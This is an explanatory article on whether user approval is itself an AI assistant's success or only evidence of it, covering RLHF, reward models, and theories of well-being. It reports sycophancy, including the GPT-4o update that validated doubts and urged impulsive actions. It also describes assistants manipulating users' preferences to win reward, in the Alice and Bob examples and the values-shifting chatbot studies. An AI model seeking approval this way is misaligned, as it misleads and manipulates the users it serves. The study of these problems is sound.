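# When user approval is the goal itself and when it is only evidence of success

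## What user approval is and two ways it can relate to success

User approval means a user's favourable response to an answer. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely heavily on it to judge how well the assistants do. They also use it to train assistants and to decide which version to release. Success means that the assistant has done the task well, by whatever standard fits that task. How closely approval and success go together is partly a question about AI training and partly an old philosophical question about whether something can be good for people who neither like it nor want it.

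A parent asks an assistant for a bedtime story about a hedgehog who is afraid of the dark, reads it to a delighted child, and taps the thumbs-up button. An hour later the parent, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks the assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The assistant gives a clear, friendly answer that a few tablets will do no harm, and the parent taps the thumbs-up again. The answer is wrong, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

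The company's records now hold two identical marks. An engineer could learn most of what there is to know about whether the story task went well from its mark, because the family wanted to enjoy a story and they did. The mark on the drug answer shows that the parent found it clear and reassuring, but it is almost no evidence about whether the tablets are safe together, since the parent asked because they did not know. Delayed approval, which a user gives after seeing some of the consequences, might well have been different.

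### The forms approval takes

Companies receive user approval in several forms. A rating is a score for a single answer. A pairwise preference is a choice between two answers to the same request. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise preferences are the more common way of collecting training data. Thumbs and emoji reactions are verdicts that users give in passing. Continued use is the least explicit form, in which the user keeps the conversation going or comes back the next day.

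These forms can disagree, even about the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers one at a time and, separately, choose between them in pairs. They then used the scores to pick a winner in each pair, so that a 5 beats a 4, and compared the results with the direct choices. For human annotators, the two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure includes cases where one method produced a tie and the other a winner, so only some of the disagreements were outright reversals. The methods probably disagreed because people scoring a single answer tended to reward dense, detailed text, while people comparing two answers paid more attention to accuracy.

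Quick reactions and continued use can also conflict as measures of approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta chose the heart emoji as a user signal to train on. Users attach it to about 0.1% of the messages from the company's assistant, and the researchers noticed that people often use it to end a conversation warmly. A company that measured approval by conversation length would count the same moment as losing the user. Over a longer period, though, reactions and continued use were weakly correlated. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

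Continued use is also the easiest form of approval to misread. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who were often very heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was otherwise. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already deep in a conversation may be more likely to reach such topics, although the analysis controlled for how far into the conversation each message came. Whatever the cause, a long conversation is weak evidence that the user was well served.

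### Constitutive and evidential approval

Approval is constitutive of success when it is itself the success, or part of it, so no further fact could show the approval to be wrong. Approval is evidential when success is a separate fact that approval indicates more or less reliably. On the natural reading of the two requests, approval is constitutive for the hedgehog story and evidential for the drug answer.

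In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the political philosopher John Rawls drew a closely related contrast between kinds of fair procedure. A criminal trial has a right result that does not depend on the trial: the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Courts design their rules to find this out, but an innocent person may go to prison even when everyone follows the rules. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. Gambling is an example of what he calls pure procedural justice. If several people make a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair, because there is no independent standard for which distribution is right. *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015), describes the difference as one of direction, since a trial procedure is just because its outcomes are just, while the outcome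 of a lottery or a bet is just because the procedure is.

User approval can be what makes a response a success, as with the story, which succeeded because the family liked it. Approval can also result from a response being good, as when a user who is competent to judge an answer about a drug likes it because it is good.

Rawls also describes a third case, perfect procedural justice, in which there is an independent standard and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If several people want equal slices of a cake, for example, they can have one person cut it and take the last piece. Rawls thinks such cases are rare in practice. User approval can be similarly reliable. A user who asks for a seven-letter word meaning a river mouth and gets "estuary" can count the letters and check the meaning, and will almost never approve of a wrong answer. Even such reliable approval is still evidential, because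 the answer has to meet a standard separate from the approval. Approval is constitutive only when there is no other standard.

Two details of Rawls's account also apply to approval. First, the result of the bets is fair only if they are voluntary and nobody cheats. Someone who thinks approval constitutes success will probably want similar conditions and count only informed approval, which users give, or would give, knowing the relevant facts and without having been manipulated. Second, people must actually carry out the fair procedure. A distribution is not fair just because fair bets could have produced it. By the same reasoning, a story that a family would probably have enjoyed has not yet succeeded with them, and a computer's prediction that they will enjoy it is only evidence, however accurate. The analogy is limited, since Rawls is concerned with the fairness of shares and approval is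 a person's response, but the point about predictions bears directly on how companies train assistants.

### How approval becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which engineers developed for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT. Unlike a question about who is president, the question of which poem is better has no answer key, so developers ask people.

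The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many requests, and people say which answer they prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a step that is easy to overlook: where several people have judged the same answers, someone has to decide how to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority.
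2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the standard version, the scores are tied to the choices by a simple equation. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

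P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it. The reward model therefore learns which answer people like better, but not whether either was good enough. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may just be the less incorrect of two wrong ones.

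RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also train with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as running a program against unit tests. These rewards do not depend on anyone liking the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several criteria behind the company's reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Before a release, OpenAI also tests the new version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

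The choices used to train a reward model often come from raters, whom companies pay to compare or score answers, rather than from users. A rater works from instructions, has some time to check the answers, and will not act on them. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022 that gave raters quite different jobs. OpenAI's researchers, training an early assistant called InstructGPT, wrote the raters' instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement.

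Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters might play. They might extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, or supply evidence about some independent matter. They might also have a kind of authority, as a jury-like sample of the public whose verdict counts because of who they are. This third role comes closest to the constitutive relation, though Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority. Even then, the authority would be over how a system should behave towards everyone, and a rater's enjoyment of a hedgehog story would not establish that the family enjoys it. When the user's approval is constitutive of success, a rater's approval is still only evidence of what the user will approve of.

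Some user approval may not be evidence of any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often produce a response without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the paper's data flipped the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

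Training on users' own reactions avoids the need for a stand-in but introduces other gaps. At Meta, users' heart reactions were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the assistant. Users also tended not to react warmly to refusals, even appropriate ones. A reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Researchers can also use people's follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that these messages were quite informative about users but gave mixed results as a training signal, helping on short questions but not on long, complex ones.

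### Sycophancy and false approval

An assistant trained to win approval may learn to win it in ways its makers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) uses "sycophancy" to mean a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one of the paper's tests, assistants from 2023 commented more favourably on the same argument when the user claimed to like it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes sycophancy as a tendency to agree with users, flatter them and help them save face even when independent judgment would be more useful. In short, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts warrant. All these definitions depend on some standard other than the user's pleasure, because without one no praise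 could be excessive.

False approval is approval of an answer that failed at the task. It often results from sycophancy, but not always. The wrong answer about ibuprofen, for example, got approval without flattering anyone. A user may also notice flattery and give the answer a thumbs-down.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Users in a small trial had seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Within three days, the company had begun to withdraw the update because the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

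In the survey data behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), truthfulness was the quality respondents requested most when asked in general terms, at 49%, with the next most common at 23%. Yet Naveed and Fain found that people liked a more truthful assistant less when they used one. They gave a single model four different sets of standing instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing back, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions. Nearly 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails, and they rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. These people never saw the factual questions, so the study does not show that they approved of false answers, but it does suggest that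 a more reliable assistant can lose approval because of its manner.

Asking whether false approval is possible in a given task is the same as asking whether approval constitutes success in that task. If success consists only in the user's approval, then any result the user approves of is a success.

### Approval in theories of well-being

Philosophers have long argued over whether people can be wrong about what is good for them. They call this subject well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Pleasure or friendship might qualify, but money doesn't, because it is good only for what it brings. Well-being differs from success at a task, since an assistant could flawlessly review the contract for a deal that ruins the client. But theories of well-being differ over how much a person's own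 attitudes can settle what is good for them, and the same differences apply to user approval. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the usual division of these theories into three families, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division but grants that it has become standard.

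*Theories of Well-being* (Crisp, 2016) defines hedonism as the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, the family's enjoyment of the story is good in itself, while their thumbs-up is only a report of that enjoyment and could be mistaken. People misremember how much they enjoyed things, and they may approve of an evening's chat that leaves them more miserable for the rest of the week.

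Desire theorists hold that what is best for people is whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole lives. This view gives a person's own attitudes the largest role, because it holds that things are good for someone only if they fulfil that person's desires. But people can approve of an answer that doesn't fulfil their desires. The parent who asked about ibuprofen wanted to avoid harm, and could feel satisfied with the answer even if the drug then harmed the parent. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if well informed, which is close to the idea of informed approval.

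According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The goods commonly include knowledge, friendship and achievement. On this view, a flattering falsehood can leave a user worse off even if the user is delighted and never finds out. Approval is then mostly evidence that the user has gained something on the list. It can still matter in itself, since many philosophers who hold these theories also list enjoyment as a good.

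### Three views

One view is that the user's approval always determines whether a task succeeded. Its defenders can admit that the parent's thumbs-up for the drug answer was a mistake, as long as "approval" means something more demanding than a tap on a screen, such as the response the parent would give if they knew the facts.

The opposite view is that approval is only ever evidence of success. On this view, even the hedgehog story has a standard separate from approval, perhaps enjoyment or the quality of the writing, and the family's approval is very good but fallible evidence that the story met it.

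The remaining view is that the relation between approval and success depends on the task. This fits most people's first reaction to the two requests, but its defenders need some way to tell when approval is the goal and when it is only evidence of success. Many requests involve both. For example, a wedding speech has to please the couple and get their names right.

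## The view that the user's approval settles success in every task

The simplest argument for this view is that users set the tasks, so their requests determine what counts as doing them well. If someone asks for a ninety-second wedding speech with no jokes, a hilarious ten-minute speech fails, however good it is. Most requests are vaguer, and the person may not know what they want until they read a draft. It then seems natural to let their reaction settle what the request left open.

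A related argument is that any other standard replaces the user's judgment with someone else's. Suppose a user asks for a short, blunt cover letter and likes the result, but the company's graders mark it down as unprofessional. The graders may be right about what employers prefer, but if the user knew that and wanted a blunt letter anyway, the company has put its own aim ahead of the user's. Critics call this paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for their own good.

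Economists have a similar idea about markets. In a 1936 book, William Harold Hutt introduced the term "consumers' sovereignty" for the ideal that consumers should direct production through what they buy and refuse to buy. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, describes it as a reworking of John Stuart Mill's idea that individuals are sovereign over themselves, with an added analogy between buying and voting. Hutt paid little attention to whether consumers would end up better off. Persky (1993) explains in *Retrospectives* that Hutt was mainly concerned with who should hold power in a free society. The same concern applies to a few AI companies deciding what counts as a good answer for hundreds of millions of people. But people with the right to decide can still make mistakes. Voters may regret the result of a fair election, even though it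 settles who will govern.

Mill's own argument in *On Liberty* (1859) is partly that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. A user who asks whether to take a job in another city knows how much they would miss their sister, and may never mention it in the chat. This argument is much weaker for the parent who asked about ibuprofen, since knowing your own life doesn't include knowing how two drugs interact. Mill also expected people to make mistakes about their own good, but he thought it was worse to let others force them to do what those others considered good for them. He was happy for people to offer advice, even unwelcome advice, so his argument doesn't support an assistant that holds back criticism of a business plan to win a thumbs-up.

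The remaining argument is that experts disagree about what is good for people. A developer who wanted to score answers by how much good they do would have to choose between hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Leaving the matter to users isn't neutral either, because the claim that people's own attitudes decide what is good for them is itself one of the disputed positions. Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that individuals decide what makes their lives go well only under theories based on life satisfaction or on desires about one's life as a whole, and not under hedonism or most desire theories. Experts also disagree much less about some subjects than others. Pharmacologists agree that ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk from warfarin, for example, while philosophers dispute whether a comforting illusion can be good for someone.

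These arguments give users a strong claim to decide, but they don't show that users are always right. Some economists have come close to saying so. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2011) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's criterion that one policy is better than another for an individual if and only if that person would choose it, given the opportunity. Robert Sugden explains in *What should economists do now?* that James Buchanan saw no useful sense in which people have preferences apart from their actual choices. If approval worked like this, users would have no separate preference that a thumbs-up could misrepresent, and the ibuprofen answer would be a success. Few people will accept that, so the view needs a more demanding kind of approval.

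### Informed approval

Desire theorists who count only well-informed desires are responding to the same problem. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, separates three versions of the theory. In the first, people are well off to the extent that they get what they actually prefer. The version he defends counts the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgment. A more extreme version counts the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities.

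Defenders of user approval can likewise argue that the parent would have withheld the thumbs-up if better informed. On this view, the answer failed by the parent's own standard, and calling it a failure doesn't require imposing a doctor's values.

Fumagalli's version requires preferences to be reasonably well informed and reasonably consistent. How much information is enough depends on the person and the choice. The parent was missing one fact, but someone deciding whether to sue a brother over an inheritance might need to know a good deal about the law, the costs and the brother.

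One complication is that information can change what a person needs. A user who asks for a beginner's explanation of inflation would find it tedious if they already understood inflation. Fumagalli's theory avoids this problem because its standard is what the informed person would want for their actual, less informed self. An informed version of the user could therefore approve of the beginner's explanation.

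Critics such as Sugden object that the idea of informed preferences assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, for which psychologists have no evidence. Fumagalli replies that we can test whether a preference is informed and consistent without assuming such an agent. He points to a method that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed, in which one option is clearly better for people than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. If their choice changes with something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, the method doesn't determine which is better, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about what the options are.

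Both situations can arise with an assistant. A user who always picks whichever draft appears first has no settled preference between the two, so the rating doesn't reflect one. A user who picks a letter in the false belief that it mentions the new deadline has made a mistake that anyone can confirm by reading the letter. Fumagalli also notes that researchers can ask factual questions to check whether people understand their options. A developer could ask the parent whether the answer had considered their other medicines. He accepts that it may be impossible to work out someone's informed preferences if their choices are inconsistent throughout.

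### What the word "informed" changes

If approval must be informed to settle success, a thumbs-up is only evidence of what the user would think if they knew more. A company that trains on raw reactions, as Meta did with hearts, therefore can't claim that whatever gets those reactions is a success by definition.

Ratings from Claude's users show that approval can differ greatly from success. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was higher than average when the transcript showed signs that the assistant had led the user to adopt false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that did not reflect their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Many of these users had already seen the consequences,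 and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers' method partly explains the low ratings, because they used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. Still, the contrast fits the idea that people withdraw their approval when they find out what went wrong and keep approving if they never do.

The obvious reason the informed parent would withdraw approval is that the tablets are dangerous, and they were dangerous before anyone approved or disapproved. If "knowing the relevant facts" includes knowing whether the answer is correct, informed approval will track correctness, but only because the definition already includes it. Fumagalli mentions a similar complaint that theories requiring complete information explain very little if that information includes the true theory of well-being.

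The defender can reply that the danger counts against the answer only because of what the parent wanted. Suppose a pharmacy lecturer writing a multiple-choice test asks for a plausible but wrong answer to the same question. The same reassuring sentence about ibuprofen would now be a success, even though the pharmacology is unchanged, because the lecturer's aim differs from the parent's. The user's aim therefore sets the standard for success, but whether an answer meets that standard depends on the facts.

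This view claims less than an informed desire theory of well-being, and in some ways it is easier to defend. Hausman denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) discusses another difficulty for desire theories. People want many things beyond their own lives, such as a win for their favourite team, and it is unclear how getting them makes those people better off. Neither problem matters much for judging a task. If a user asks for a petition to save a distant forest, the petition can succeed without doing the user any good.

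### Wants that adapt to what is on offer

Informed approval deals well with false beliefs, but people's wants can also go wrong without any false belief. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. That fox is mistaken, and tasting the grapes would correct him. But he might instead have stopped wanting grapes. Elster calls a want that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. In the title chapter, he asks why satisfying people's wants should guide social choices if the available options have already shaped those wants.

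Someone who can't afford a doctor might ask a chatbot about their health for years, get short, generic answers, and come to feel that these are all they want. They would give each answer a thumbs-up, and they might have no false belief to correct.

Elster has two objections to treating such wants as the standard. If wants adapted perfectly, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so the standard would give no guidance. It also seems plain that the fox would have been better off with the grapes. The first objection matters in practice for a developer, because approval ratings can rise when answers improve or when users expect less, and the ratings don't show which has happened.

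But not all adaptation is bad. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to what is available, and it would be odd to call that love defective. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational, and that people's own appraisal of them separates the good ones from the bad. Elster contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists who deliberately set out to want less. Colburn argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) that the problem is covert influence, where a preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of.

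Defenders of user approval can use these ideas without appealing to an outside authority. They can include the history of a want among the facts the user should know, and ask whether the user would still want the same thing. Suppose the chatbot user learns that fuller answers are possible and that years of thin ones had lowered their hopes. If they still prefer the short version, their approval should stand. The test isn't perfect, because people who have learned to expect little may also be undemanding when they judge their own wants.

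### Assistants that change what users want

An assistant trained to maximise approval can get more of it by changing what its users approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health leaves them more satisfied than encouraging good habits does. It soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up eating badly and sincerely content. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her request, but giving her more information now might not help, because she might already know exactly what fast food does to her and no longer mind.

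In their example of this incentive, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences. But seeing it makes him want more, so each later one scores +100. After two steps the total is zero, and after three it is +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

Experimental evidence suggests that chatbots can change people's values, and that users' opinions of the chatbot give little sign of it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a chatbot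 that kept to non-moral topics. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The persuasive chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift the same way on their own, but the researchers report that this drift doesn't explain the result. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

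*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), a study of 200 American adults, found a weaker and briefer effect from ordinary assistants. Participants discussed someone else's dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. They then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who had read a fixed AI-written text did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. How participants perceived the assistant didn't predict how much their priorities changed.

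If an assistant can change what a user wants, someone has to decide which of the user's wants count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find problems with all of them. If success is judged by what Alice wants at the end, the assistant has an incentive to manipulate her. If it is judged by what she wanted at the start, she can't benefit from changing her mind, and a therapy chatbot that followed the same rule would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient once endorsed. The most cautious answer permits only what every possible version of the person would find at least as good as the assistant's doing nothing, so in Bob's case the assistant could only do nothing.

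The defender's best reply is that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) makes this point in distinguishing permissible change from manipulation. Someone may be glad for a teacher to change their taste in music but resent an advertiser for doing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) similarly proposes that AI systems should influence preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, with limits that guard against manipulation. By that standard Alice's assistant failed her, since she had told it in advance which later wishes to ignore. An assistant might also alter a user's preferences about how they change, which is a reason for users to state them early. Alice could also say what would properly change her mind, such as a talk with her doctor, so that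 her first request doesn't bind her permanently.

### Authority over aims

The user still has authority over aims, including what the answer is for and which trade-offs are acceptable, even ones an expert would think foolish. This authority belongs to the person who made the request, unlike the jury-like authority that Coyne considers for raters. The parent may decide that a quick, slightly risky remedy is better than a week of pain, and an assistant that has explained the risk is not entitled to count that choice as a failed task. Users can also revise their aims halfway through, as people often do when they see a first draft.

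The user's authority has limits. Mill applied his principle to adults' conduct in matters that mainly concern themselves, and a user can't make defrauding a neighbour acceptable by approving of it. The user's authority over an aim also doesn't extend to whether an answer achieves it. The parent can insist on an answer that relieves their back pain without harming them, but whether ibuprofen will do that depends on how it interacts with warfarin, which the parent's approval can't change.

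## The view that approval is only ever evidence

A parent's approval can't make ibuprofen safe, and perhaps a user's approval never makes an answer a success either. The most developed version of this idea comes from economics, where it is about people's welfare rather than success at a task.

### Preferences as a sign of welfare

A council deciding whether to build a footbridge might use cost-benefit analysis, which compares an estimate of how much residents would pay for the bridge with what it would cost. This method treats what people would pay as an indication of what they prefer, and the satisfaction of their preferences as the measure of their welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, for two reasons. Preferences aren't always about one's own good, since a resident might be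 willing to pay only for the sake of a neighbour's children. And even a purely selfish resident might want the bridge because of a false belief about where it will lead.

They still think economists can use the method, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what welfare is. It requires only that preferences be evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whether that is pleasure, friendship or something else. Similarly, a doctor can treat a fever as a sign of infection without thinking that the fever is the infection. Fumagalli contrasts this account with his own theory, that welfare is the satisfaction of a person's informed preferences.

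Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that the best reason for governments to follow people's preferences is that preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people, and that where they aren't, there is little reason to satisfy them. By the same reasoning, an AI company has little reason to pursue thumbs-ups on questions where a thumbs-up is poor evidence that the answer helped the user.

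### When a choice is good evidence

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions under which Hausman thinks people's choices are good evidence of what is good for them:

1. They have true beliefs about what the available options are.
2. They are competent to judge what is good for them.
3. They choose with their own good in view.

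Hersch illustrates these with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone who knows that the drink is deadly, understands that dying would be bad for them and wants what is good for them won't drink it. But a person who has never heard of arsenic might. Someone who knows it is deadly might also drink it if nothing else would convince the authorities that the same poison is in millions of people's water. Hersch's more ordinary cases are a smoker who knows better but lacks the willpower to stop, and a slightly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger.

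Users who rate an assistant often lack true beliefs about their options. The parent didn't know the answer about ibuprofen was false. Even when an answer is accurate, the user usually sees only one or two of the many the assistant could have given. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease and gets a readable page that omits the landlord's right to end the lease early. The tenant can't rank it below a summary that mentions this right, because they don't know the right exists.

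A user can also know exactly what an answer contains but misjudge what it will do for them. A student may see that the assistant has rewritten every paragraph of an essay and wrongly believe that reading the new version is teaching them to write. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who use AI to get around a gap in their skills can gain a false sense of competence while their real understanding weakens. Users' ability to judge an answer also varies with the subject, since most people can tell whether a condolence letter sounds like them but few can tell whether a will is valid.

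People also give ratings for reasons that have little to do with their own good. Some of Meta's users tapped a heart to say goodbye. Others may want to punish a refusal or, like Hersch's smoker, may enjoy a third hour of chat they know they will regret. But a rating can be sound even when it has nothing to do with the rater's own good. A teacher may approve of a worksheet because it suits a class of nine-year-olds, and that approval may be excellent evidence about the worksheet.

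Hausman's conditions must therefore be adjusted to fit tasks. A user's approval is good evidence that a task went well if the user knows what the answer contains and what else was possible, can tell whether it does the job, and approves of it for that reason. The person who checked the letters and meaning of "estuary" meets all these conditions, and the parent with the back pain doesn't. The conditions don't favour the user's own verdict over anyone else's. A pharmacist whom the company pays to rate the ibuprofen answer gives much better evidence than the parent does.

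Someone who holds this view can say the same about the hedgehog story. The parent taps the thumbs-up because the child has gone quiet, but the child is lying awake worrying about the hedgehog. If the point of the story was for the child to enjoy it, the tap was misleading evidence of success.

### Doubts about reliability

The philosopher Alexander Sarch objects that Hausman and McPherson haven't shown that preferences are reliable evidence of well-being. The usual way to test a sign is to compare it with the thing it is a sign of, as when a mechanic checks a fuel gauge by measuring the fuel. To test preferences like this, an economist would need another way to tell how well people's lives are going. A theory of well-being might supply one, but Hausman and McPherson want to do without such a theory.

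This objection is easy to answer for many of the tasks people give to assistants. A programmer can run the code, a pharmacist can check an answer about ibuprofen, and researchers can then count how often users approved of failures. It is much harder to answer when a user asks whether to end a marriage. Nobody has an answer key for that question, so it is hard to measure how often people approve of bad advice about it.

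In place of a theory of well-being, Hausman uses platitudes, which are claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad for them. Economists can use platitudes to judge whether people in a given situation are choosing competently and for their own good. But Hersch points out that where a platitude applies, nobody needs to look at choices. A government doesn't have to study patients' choices to learn that illness is bad for them. Hersch therefore suggests a more charitable reading, in which platitudes tell economists in what kinds of situation people choose well. On this reading, economists can then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

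Hersch's main objection is that platitudes support other measures just as well. Most people would agree that individuals are usually good judges of how their own lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction count as evidence too. These surveys have known faults: in experiments that Hersch cites, people reported being much happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copy machine or receiving a chocolate bar. But choices are also imperfect evidence, and when the two disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust one over the other.

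One of Hersch's examples of such a disagreement comes from a 1996 study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' later preferences barely correlated with the procedure's length (0.03), but correlated fairly strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain at any point and the mean pain over the last three minutes. Suppose a short procedure's pain peaks at 8 out of 10 and stays there for the last three minutes, so its average is 8. A longer procedure is the same but continues for three more minutes at a pain level of 2, so its average is 5. Patients would tend to prefer the longer one, although it involves all the pain of the short one and some more.

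If people judged conversations in a similar way, an hour of useless advice that ended with a warm compliment could earn a thumbs-up. The company might then have a good rating, but also a transcript full of frustration and a lukewarm survey reply a week later.

Hersch thinks that policy-makers in this position must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or stop trying to promote well-being. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman argues that economists do better to measure welfare by preferences than by happiness, and he criticises Kahneman's proposal that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. Hersch accepts that preferences may be easier to work with and that using them may show more respect for people's autonomy, but he points out that neither advantage makes them a more accurate measure of well-being.

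Developers can sometimes avoid this problem because users set the aims. The parent cares about pain and bleeding, which is clear without a theory of well-being. Hersch's objection is strongest when users want help with their lives in general and have no particular result in mind. These are also the conversations in which researchers most want assistants to stop aiming at approval.

### Proposals to aim at long-term well-being

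Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. The researchers describe someone who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous signals from a love interest. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true each time. But over several weeks, such replies can keep the person from facing the likely answer, and ratings of individual replies would not reflect that harm.

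In the proposed design, users choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. Developers would judge how well this works by later results, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. They could learn about these results from voluntary follow-up surveys and might eventually use them in training.

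Some of these results are themselves forms of approval. A person who reports no regret a month after taking advice is giving delayed approval. This is often better evidence than a thumbs-up, but it can still mislead if the person never learns that the advice was bad or has come to expect less. Anderson and colleagues also mention standard life-satisfaction questionnaires, so Hersch's question about which measure to trust applies to their proposal too.

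They would keep immediate approval as the objective for coding, summarising and retrieving information because, they argue, people can judge success straight away. That seems too generous for summaries. People often ask for a summary because they haven't read the document, so they can't tell what is missing.

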